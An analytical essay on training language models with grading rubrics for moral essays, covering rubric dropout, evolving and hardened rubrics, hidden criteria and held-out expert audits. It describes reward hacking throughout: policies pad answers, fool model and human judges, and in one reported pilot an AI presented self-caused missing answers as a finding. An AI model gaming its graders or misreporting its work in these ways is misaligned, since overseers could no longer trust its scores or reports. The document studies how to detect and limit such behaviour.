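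On the sample rubric for the essay on eating animals, Essay B leads Essay A by 6 points to 5, even though B never supports its central premise. If each step keeps three of the six criteria, there are 20 possible draws. Essay B scores higher in 10 of them, Essay A in 8, and they tie in 2. This reduces B's average lead from 1 point to 0.5 but doesn't eliminate it. Random draws can't correct bad weights or add a criterion that the pool lacks.

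The equality is exact only for the plain weighted sum. In practice, trainers normalize the scores, and this breaks it in two places.

Dividing by the total weight of the criteria kept can change how much each criterion counts on average. Suppose a rubric has weights of 1, 1 and 3, and each step keeps two of the three criteria at random. The heavy criterion accounts for 60% of the full score but only 50% of the average score across draws, because the divisor is larger whenever that criterion is present. With GRPO, this makes no difference if all drafts in a group face the same draw, because their shared divisor cancels.

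GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes with the draw of criteria, so the division does not cancel. In a group of two drafts, the higher-scoring one gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the margin. Suppose draft A alone meets a criterion worth 4, while draft B alone meets three criteria worth 1 each. A wins on the full rubric. But if each criterion has a 60% chance of being dropped, A wins only 40% of the draws and B wins 47%, so training favors B on average. At 50% dropout, A still wins more often, but only by 50% to 44%.

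Normalization therefore favors drafts that score well under many draws over drafts that score very well under only a few. This is a little like risk aversion, and it may partly explain why random draws can help. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the training without the division.

### Rubric Dropout in training

Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout in August 2026 and tested it on medical and scientific questions. At each training step, the method randomly drops a chosen share of each prompt's criteria but always keeps at least three. GPT-4o-mini then graded all 16 drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded the policy on separate benchmarks whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The table gives the results for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters. The late scores are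 averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Highest reference score | Late reference score | Criteria that only the training judge accepted, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
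| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |

Dropout substantially improved the science result, but most of the decline remained. Without dropout, the reference score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. With 50% dropout, it fell 16.4 points, about a quarter less. The policy's score on the full training rubric stayed near 95% in both runs, so a developer watching only that score would have missed both the decline and the improvement.

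The medical gains are small enough that they could be chance. Yang and colleagues trained nearly every policy only once, but they ran 50% dropout twice on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter policy. One run had a late reference score of 26.2, three points above the run without dropout, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below it. A 2-point gain from a single run is therefore weak evidence. The findings that 50% was the best of the five medical settings and that 60% was worse than no dropout are also weakly supported. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and smaller policies also improved in science, by 2 to 5 points.

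The improvement was mostly in criteria that require some substance. At step 600 of the science runs, the reference judge accepted 56% of the criteria that ask for a comparison, up from 42% without dropout. For criteria that ask for an example, acceptance rose only from 60% to 63%. The policy trained without dropout gave answers late in training that were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science all of these answers reached the length limit.

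Dropout probably does more than slow the policy's progress toward the same bad state. Yang and colleagues compared policies at points where the training judge was giving the same share of undeserved credit. In science, when that share was 35%, the reference score was 52.5 with dropout and 50.8 without. In medicine, at 40%, it was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without. The dropout runs also stayed ahead when training lasted two full passes through the data. These comparisons, too, rest on single runs.

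### Noise as an explanation

Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by adding noise, and that the noise does most to hold back drafts that depend on one criterion. Let δₖ be how far a draft's verdict on criterion k is above the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the draft's advantage has a variance across draws of

f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ².

Randomly dropping criteria adds more noise to an advantage concentrated in one criterion, because the variance depends on the square of the advantage on each criterion. Suppose two drafts each have an advantage of 3 on the full rubric. One gets all of it from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 from each of three criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently with 50% probability, both have an expected advantage of 1.5, but the variance is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Noisy signals slow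 learning, so a model should learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than an equally large improvement across several.

Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition and say they haven't established it as the mechanism. In the sample rubric for moral essays, support for the central premise carries the most weight. A draft that improves only by supplying that support gets the kind of concentrated advantage that dropout makes noisy. If the intuition is right, dropout would therefore slow a model in learning to support its central premise as well as in learning superficial tricks. A developer could exempt essential criteria from dropout, an option Yang and colleagues mention but did not try.

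Dropout also has a limited effect on generic criteria. "Well organized" may appear in the rubrics for thousands of prompts, and with 50% dropout the policy is still rewarded for a tidy layout on about half of them. Dropout has a larger effect on criteria specific to one prompt. The main runs went through the data only about 1.3 times, so many of these criteria never affected training.

### Dropping duplicates together

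Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once. A rubric for moral essays might ask a writer to name an objection, to consider an opposing view and to acknowledge a counterargument. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all three is only 0.5³ = 0.125. Otherwise, a paragraph beginning "Some will object" still earns some credit.

Block dropout groups such criteria and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement is removed with probability 0.5. Yang and colleagues grouped the criteria before training by how similar their wording was. In six comparisons across two subjects and three policy sizes, block dropout raised the late reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout. The largest gain comes from the medical setting they ran twice, and compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, independent dropout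 was ahead by 1.1 points.

The other five comparisons still point the same way, and the reasoning behind the method is sound. For moral essays, the difficulty would be finding duplicate criteria. "Presents the dilemma fairly" and "acknowledges a counterargument" share few words, but one stock paragraph might satisfy both. Grouping criteria by wording might miss this overlap, but grouping them by how often the same drafts satisfy them would catch it.

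### Criteria that change with the policy

Rewriting the criteria changes a policy's average reward, so the argument that random draws leave the target unchanged doesn't apply. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with a human-written rubric for each prompt and add to it at every step. A model, o3-mini, compares eight drafts by the current policy with eight by an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria, about eight per prompt after it removes duplicates. One new criterion was that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", the same fault that long medical checklists encouraged.

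A bound on the error in the training signal supports the method. If quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error is at most proportional to the total weight of the omitted criteria. Adding criteria that belong to the sum lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that new criteria do belong, which is a big assumption when a model writes them and even experts disagree about which ones belong.

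The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter policy beat a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. The last column corrects for response length.

| Training score | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall rating, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubric plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
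| Adding criteria from comparisons with the initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Adding criteria from comparisons with the previous step's policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The last column, which corrects for length, is more informative than the rise from 46.4% to 55.0%. After that correction, training on the human-written rubric produced no gain, the new criteria added 2 to 3 points, and general requirements that never changed added almost as much. So the benefit on this benchmark may come largely from having criteria that discourage padding, whether or not they change. Adaptive criteria had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, where the best version won 56.5% of comparisons, against 53.8% for the general requirements.

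*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations. A rubric writer receives all of the model's reports on a question, along with the search results behind them. It writes positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for tricks in the reports, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. The method then discards any criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps those on which the scores vary most.

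Training without the evolving criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points on average across three benchmarks, and the gap widened as training went on. We would expect this if a fixed rubric gradually becomes easier to exploit, though Shao and colleagues attribute it to the new knowledge that the policy finds. The gain from evolving criteria is modest compared with that from training as a whole, which raised the finished model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

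Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores may conflict with a result from the dropout experiments. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to criteria on which the drafts' verdicts varied most, and the late medical score was 1.2 points worse than with no change. That drop is well within the variation between runs, so there may be no conflict. Yang and colleagues suspect that the weighting focuses training on the criteria that the policy is currently learning to exploit. DR Tulu may avoid this problem because its rubric writer can add a penalty for the exploit.

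### Does the changing matter, or just the better rubric?

Fan and Yoon come closest to separating the two. Their MetaRubric, from October 2026, trains the policy in stages and revises the rubric between them. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A model also rewrites vague criteria. A revision takes effect only if it brings the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on separate responses and a reviewer confirms that the original requirement hasn't changed.

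The revisions made criteria more specific. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", which a passing remark about regional differences no longer satisfies. Zhu and Lazar's repairs to MoReBench's moral rubrics often loosened the wording instead. MetaRubric's approach may suit moral essays less well, because a moral dilemma usually has several good lines of argument, while a medical question often has one thing the answer must ask or say.

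On the hard portion of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 8.8 for accuracy before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 after training with MetaRubric. Revising the rubric accounts for only part of the gain, because MetaRubric also requires evidence in the response before it gives credit and checks whether a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone. With those two features but frozen criteria and weights, the policy scored about 9.9.

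Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final version of the rubric, which they kept fixed. It scored only 9.0, a gain one-twentieth the size of MetaRubric's and smaller than that from ordinary training with the original rubric. They infer that the sequence of revisions matters because each one addresses the errors the policy is making at the time. That would be an advantage over any fixed rubric, however good. But each result comes from one run, and another training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, reached 13.3 with no revisions.

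Criteria written from the policy's own drafts carry an extra risk for moral essays. If one draft defends eating animals and the other condemns it, a model asked what distinguishes the better draft may write its own moral opinion into the rubric. Later drafts would then lean toward that opinion and supply more examples of it. Assigning each essay's conclusion in the prompt would remove the most obvious form of this. An expert could also read a sample of the new criteria at each stage, but nobody could read all of them when a model writes about eight per prompt at every step.

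### Hardening the rubric before training

A developer who wants to know the criteria in advance can look for loopholes, repair them, and then leave the list alone. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by having an attacker write deliberately bad answers that satisfy the rubric, then repairing the rubric. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the repairs mostly replaced weak criteria instead of adding new ones.

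The researchers also trained three small policies on these rubrics and compared them with policies trained on four other kinds of model-written rubric. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. With the largest Qwen2.5 policy, its win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly lower than that of the refined rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* (39.6% against 40.0%), but higher after correcting for length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests that the policy relied less on padding, but it is only indirect evidence about reward hacking. The researchers report no reference score during training that could show whether or when the policy began to exploit the rubrics' remaining flaws.

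For moral essays, a hardened rubric has the advantage that philosophers can read and dispute it before anyone trains on it. Its weakness is that the attacker stops after a few rounds, and the policy then has hundreds of training steps to find something the attacker missed. A developer could harden a rubric and then drop criteria at random, but no published experiment appears to have combined the two methods.

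### Criteria that never enter training

Criteria that are never part of the reward can't improve the policy, but they can provide a reference score, as the benchmark rubrics did in the dropout experiments.

Hidden criteria can lose their value even if nobody trains on them directly. Suppose a developer saves 30 versions of a policy and releases the one with the highest hidden score. That score is probably slightly too high because the developer used it to select the version, as in best-of-30 sampling. The optimization pressure is stronger if the developer reads the failures and writes new training criteria to match. A partial solution is to use one hidden set of criteria to choose a version and another, only once, to evaluate it. Experts who judge essays without a list raise further questions, since they may not know what standard they are applying.

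### Is it fair to judge moral arguments by secret standards?

Secrecy seems especially hard to defend in ethics. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person acting could not make its principle public. One need not accept anything so strong to feel the force of the objection:

1. The criteria for a good moral argument are themselves open to dispute, and some of them rest on moral judgments.
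2. People can dispute a criterion only if they know what it is.
3. So a secret criterion lets whoever wrote it impose a moral judgment that nobody can challenge.

A hidden criterion might deduct points from any essay that counts the loss of a hen's future as a harm. The deduction would appear to reflect the essay's quality, but it would actually penalize one position in the debate about eating animals.

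The best reply is that a developer can publish general standards while keeping specific checks secret. For example, it can publish the standard that a conclusion must follow from the premises without any term changing its meaning, but not reveal that one of the test prompts invites an equivocation on "harm". Unseen exams work this way, with a public syllabus and secret questions. Some law works this way too. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that somewhat vague standards in taxation and contracts are harder to game than precise rules, because people who can't exploit a standard's exact wording have to follow its spirit.

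This reply seems right, but only if the specific checks really apply the published standard. The deduction for mentioning a hen's future does not apply any neutral standard of reasoning, yet a developer could hide it under a heading such as "relevance", and outsiders would have no way to tell. Reviewers with different moral views could inspect the checks in confidence before use, and the developer could publish them after retiring them. Publication would spoil the old checks for any future models that trained on them, but it would let critics find out whether the grading had been fair.

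The objection has less force against drawing criteria at random. A developer can publish the whole pool of criteria and the odds of dropping each one, and the policy still can't predict which will count at the next training step. Criteria that a model writes during training are more troubling, even if the developer keeps a complete public record of them. People can challenge a moral judgment in that record only if somebody finds it among thousands of others.

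## Auditing with experts kept out of training

If the judge that scored the policy in training also applies the hidden criteria, its mistakes carry over to the check. A developer can use a different model or people instead. In a held-out audit, experts grade the policy's essays, and nobody uses their verdicts to train the policy or to choose among versions of it.

### What each check can miss

| What the developer holds out | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
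|---|---|---|
| Criteria, with the same judge | Things the training rubric omits | The judge's own errors, such as crediting support that an essay only hints at |
| Judge model, with the same criteria | The training judge's errors | Things the rubric omits, and errors that both models make |
| Human experts | Both kinds of fault | Assumptions that the experts share, and bad arguments that persuade them |

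The held-out physician criteria exposed the damage done by summed scores, but a language model still applied those criteria. Developers can afford a second judge model if they use it sparingly. In the dropout experiments, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues ran it only at intervals. Because the reference judge's errors might have changed along with the policy, they also examined which criteria only the training judge accepted and how the policy's writing had changed. Both checks suggested template-like shortcuts rather than a quirk of the reference judge. But Liu and colleagues' policy fooled both its reference judge and GPT-4.1 with the same kind of deception, so two model judges can miss the same problem.

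Wen and colleagues found that a trained policy can also fool human evaluators, who in their study had only a few minutes per answer. The argument for using experts is that they probably share fewer mistakes with the training judge than another model would. Nobody seems to have measured this for moral essays.

### Setting up the audit

The auditors should have had no part in making the training score. If a policy is trained against the judge that learned from the ratings in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, the people who gave those ratings would be poor auditors of it, because the policy would have been trained indirectly to please them.

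The experts also need to grade essays by the untrained policy, mixed in with the others. If they find 40% of the trained policy's essays acceptable, training may have made the essays worse or the prompts may just be hard. Auditors can only tell which by comparing that figure with the share of the untrained policy's essays that the experts accept.

The audit should cover the version the developer intends to release, which usually comes from late in training. In the largest medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Experts who read answers from step 240 would have seen the policy at its best. An easily computed signal such as the self-internalization gap can help pick an earlier version to compare with the release version.

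Blinding is difficult. Even with the sources hidden, Cooper and colleagues' raters could often tell which critiques a model had written. In an audit of two versions of a policy, a model wrote everything, but training changes how it writes. The medical policies trained on a sum wrote four times as much as the untrained one, and an expert would soon learn to tell them apart. Cutting the essays to equal length would hide excess length, one of the faults the audit is meant to find. The developer can at least ask the experts, after they finish, to guess which version wrote each essay, and report how often they were right.

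Experts also shouldn't see the model judges' ratings. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings on the 52 test critiques while able to see those of the best model judges, and her average distance from the group's eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. It fell partly because her own final ratings were included in that average. Her impression was that most of the benefit came from rechecking and that the models added little. Experts would therefore lose little if the models' ratings were hidden, and they would be less exposed to the errors they are supposed to catch.

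### What it costs to detect a decline

Suppose that 50% of the untrained policy's essays are acceptable and that training has lowered the figure to 40%. By the usual convention, an audit should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of essays it needs from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

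where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. This gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, so call it 390. At ten minutes per essay, two models take 130 hours. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, which would put the total anywhere from 65 to 195 hours. Smaller declines cost far more, because the difference is squared. A fall of 5 points takes about 1,560 essays per model and 520 hours.

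The formula also assumes that the essays are independent, which in practice means one essay per prompt. If each model writes ten essays per prompt and verdicts on essays from the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.1, the audit needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many essays.

Pairing reduces the expert time needed. Both models write on the same prompts, and the developer compares the verdicts prompt by prompt. Suppose that both essays are acceptable on 30% of prompts, neither is on 40%, only the untrained policy's is on 20%, and only the trained policy's is on 10%. The difference is still 10 points, but the prompts on which the two models do equally well no longer add noise. About 233 prompts are now enough, which takes 78 hours. Pairing saves time only if some prompts are harder than others for both models, so that one model's success on a prompt helps predict the other's.

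Targeted sampling helps most in finding faults. Suppose that two model judges disagree about 20% of the trained policy's essays, and that the central premise lacks support in 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Experts who read essays at random need 24 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such fault, but only 6 if they read the disputed ones. To estimate how common the fault is, they could read 100 essays from each group and weight the results:

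0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

That estimate is about as precise as one from 260 essays drawn at random, so the saving is smaller. The unweighted figure, 22.5%, would be badly wrong. The experts can't skip the undisputed essays, because that group contains any errors both judges make.

The developer should also write down in advance what result would stop a release. Checking the results ten times as they come in, and stopping at the first significant difference, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. The burden of proof matters even more. If the developer releases the policy unless the audit finds a significant fall, a policy that is 10 points worse gets through 20% of the time, and a smaller audit makes it easier to pass. I'd reverse the burden and release only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of 10 points or more. Then a policy that is 10 points worse passes only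 2.5% of the time, while one that is exactly as good as the baseline still passes about 80% of the time with 390 essays per model.

### How far experts agree

All of these figures treat the expert's verdict as correct. Researchers usually use kappa to measure how far two graders agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. No published study seems to have reported a kappa for ethicists grading model-written moral essays blind.

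Cooper and colleagues' work is the closest, although it covers subjects besides ethics, such as decision theory and politics, and uses a different measure. On the 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper rated, his ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.208. Two other experts, who rated fewer critiques, differed from her by 0.151 and 0.159. So before experts had discussed a critique, their ratings were somewhat closer to one another's than the best model's were to theirs.

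For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators, whom the paper does not describe as ethicists, chose the better action in 100 everyday moral dilemmas. One pair agreed on 65% of the dilemmas, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30. Kappa for all three was 0.32. When the same people judged whether the person described in the dilemma would benefit, kappa was 0.92. People can agree much more on narrow questions than on what is right overall, so audit questions should be as narrow as the audit's purpose allows.

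Physicians' grading of medical answers gives a sense of how much agreement to hope for when answers are easier to check than moral arguments. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, with average kappas between 0.56 and 0.66. They agreed on 89% of one weak model's answers, but kappa was only about 0.62 because they accepted so few of its answers that they would often have agreed by chance. Auditors reading a badly degraded policy's essays would face the same problem, so a high percentage of agreement should not reassure them.

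Audits need more essays when experts disagree. Suppose experts misjudge a share e of essays at random, equally often in each direction. A true difference of 10 points then shrinks to 10 × (1 − 2e), and when about half the essays are acceptable, kappa between two such experts is (1 − 2e)². The audit therefore needs roughly 390 ÷ kappa essays per model, which is 650 with a kappa of 0.6 and about 1,220 with 0.32.

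Since essays cost almost nothing to generate and experts' time is expensive, it is better to have one expert read each essay, with a second reader on a small share of them to measure agreement. With a kappa of 0.32, taking the majority verdict of three experts would reduce the number of essays needed to about 675 but raise the number of readings to more than 2,000.

### Two models that lead an automated index and still fall short

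The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lead the index, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that their scores match. Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including Astra and Fable, met that standard.

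A model can meet most of a rubric and still fail, as an earlier round with older versions of both models shows. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. They count this as a failure, partly because the items met may be the easy ones, and consider a model fit to take over a task only if it meets 100%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. That finding had no sound support, like the conclusion of Essay B on eating animals.

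I wouldn't give this case too much weight. The earlier round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two could shift the average a good deal. Hong and colleagues don't mention blinding. The index and the office tasks also measure different abilities, so both results could be right. Mowshowitz's impression is that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That might help explain its place on the index, but many benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Epoch's staff graded with a rubric, so the case supports expert graders over automated scores, but not holistic judgment over criteria.

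Language models used as judges also tend to favor their own output, so an audit will probably overrate a policy if the developer replaces the experts with that policy or a closely related model.

### How an audit wears out

Like hidden criteria, an audit becomes a training signal when developers act on it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a policy, each of which writes acceptable essays half the time. If experts audit 390 essays from each version and the developer releases the highest-scoring one, the experts will have rated about 55% of its essays acceptable, on average. The extra 5 points are luck and would disappear in a new audit.

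Statisticians know this as the problem of reusing holdout data, the examples an analyst sets aside to check a result. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated it using data in which none of the 10,000 features was related to the label the analyst was trying to predict. By keeping features that looked predictive in both the training data and the holdout, the analyst built a classifier that seemed to be right more than 60% of the time on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. Their remedy is to limit what the analyst learns from the holdout. If the training and holdout results roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added.

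Blum and Hardt studied competition leaderboards in *The Ladder*, from the same year. A competitor who knows nothing can submit random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With 100 submissions and 400 yes-or-no questions, the combination will score about 61% on the leaderboard but do no better than chance on new questions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, which hides most of the small accidental gains this trick depends on.

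Their guarantee needs far more data than an expert audit can supply. For ten audits on 390 essays, it allows an error of about 28 percentage points, ignoring constants. The idea still applies, because the less developers learn from an audit, the less they can fit their policy to it.

The simplest version is to tell them only whether the policy passed. Suppose a developer submits five versions, each 10 points worse than the baseline, and each audit uses fresh essays from both models. If a version passes unless the audit finds a significant fall, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Under the stricter rule, it is 12%. To keep it below 5%, the developer could use a stricter interval that passes only 1% of such versions at each attempt, which takes about 500 essays per model instead of 390.

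This limit holds even if the prompts stay the same, as long as the developer learns only that the last version failed. It no longer holds once somebody reads the failed essays and changes the training rubric. That may be the most useful way to use the essays, because the experts' comments can show what the rubric omits. But the next version may then learn a stock sentence that satisfies those experts on those prompts.

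The developer should treat any audit that has influenced the policy as development data from then on. The developer can run as many of these audits as the budget allows, but should save one set of prompts, and experts who took no part in earlier rounds, for a single final audit. If the policy fails that audit and the developer trains it further, the next final audit needs new prompts and new experts. Qualified ethicists are scarce, so the developer will probably run out of new experts before new prompts.

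### What experts on both sides can see

A skeptic could still doubt the experts. Moral philosophers disagree about most important moral questions, those from the same tradition share assumptions they don't think to question, and good writing can lead them to accept a bad argument. Averaging over more essays won't remove an error that every expert makes.

The skeptic is right that experts can't certify a moral argument as good. But a developer only needs to know whether training has made the essays worse in ways that people with different moral views can recognize. Suppose one expert believes that a painless death wrongs a hen and another denies it. Both can see that Essay B gives no reason for the premise its conclusion depends on. Cooper and colleagues' raters likewise agreed on the strength of a critique while disagreeing about its conclusion, though the researchers add that other raters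 might have produced different results.

They also found that raters could usually identify a reason for disagreements at the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1. In the middle, ratings could differ by up to 0.3 with no concrete reason. One position in their dataset holds that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique appeals to a person-affecting view, roughly that an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. Raters could credit the critique for its intuitive appeal or mark it down for the known problems with such views, and they didn't always agree on how to weigh the two. An audit should check whether the essay states the view, applies it correctly and gives any reason to accept it, and should leave aside questions of weighing like this one.

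The developer can count a gap only if two experts report it, one who accepts the essay's conclusion and one who rejects it. If each expert finds a real gap 70% of the time and reports an imaginary one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the pair will confirm 49% of real gaps and 1% of imaginary ones. The pair will also miss about half the real gaps in the untrained policy's essays, so the developer can still compare the two policies, and the confirmed gaps are hard to dismiss as moral disagreement.

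Assumptions that all the auditors share are harder to deal with. If every auditor assumes that only an animal's own welfare matters, none of them will notice when an essay assumes it too. Recruiting auditors from several traditions helps to the extent that the traditions differ on the point. A clean audit shows only that these experts found nothing, though any missing premise they do find still counts against the policy.

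Persuasion is the most dangerous of the three problems because it can reverse the result. Suppose the central premise lacks support in 30% of the untrained policy's essays and 40% of the trained policy's. If experts notice 90% of these gaps in the untrained policy's plain prose but only 60% in the trained policy's smoother prose, they will report gaps in 27% of the untrained policy's essays and 24% of the trained policy's. The trained policy will then look better even though it is worse.

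The developer can test for this by planting faults. An editor takes essays by both versions that do support their central premise, deletes the support, smooths over the gap, and mixes the essays in with the rest. If the experts catch 90% of the planted gaps in one version's essays and 60% in the other's, dividing the reported rates by these figures recovers the true 30% and 40%. The correction assumes that planted gaps are as hard to spot as natural ones and that the experts never report a gap that isn't there. A policy that has learned to disguise a missing premise will probably do it better than the editor, so the corrected figure for the trained policy may still be too low.

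Experts can also guard against being persuaded too easily by quoting the sentence that supports the premise before they give credit for it, since they may find that there is no such sentence. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models sometimes seem to make a correct point by accident and then show in the next lines that they haven't understood it. They also noticed that a rater who already knows the good version of an argument can easily read it into a vague one.
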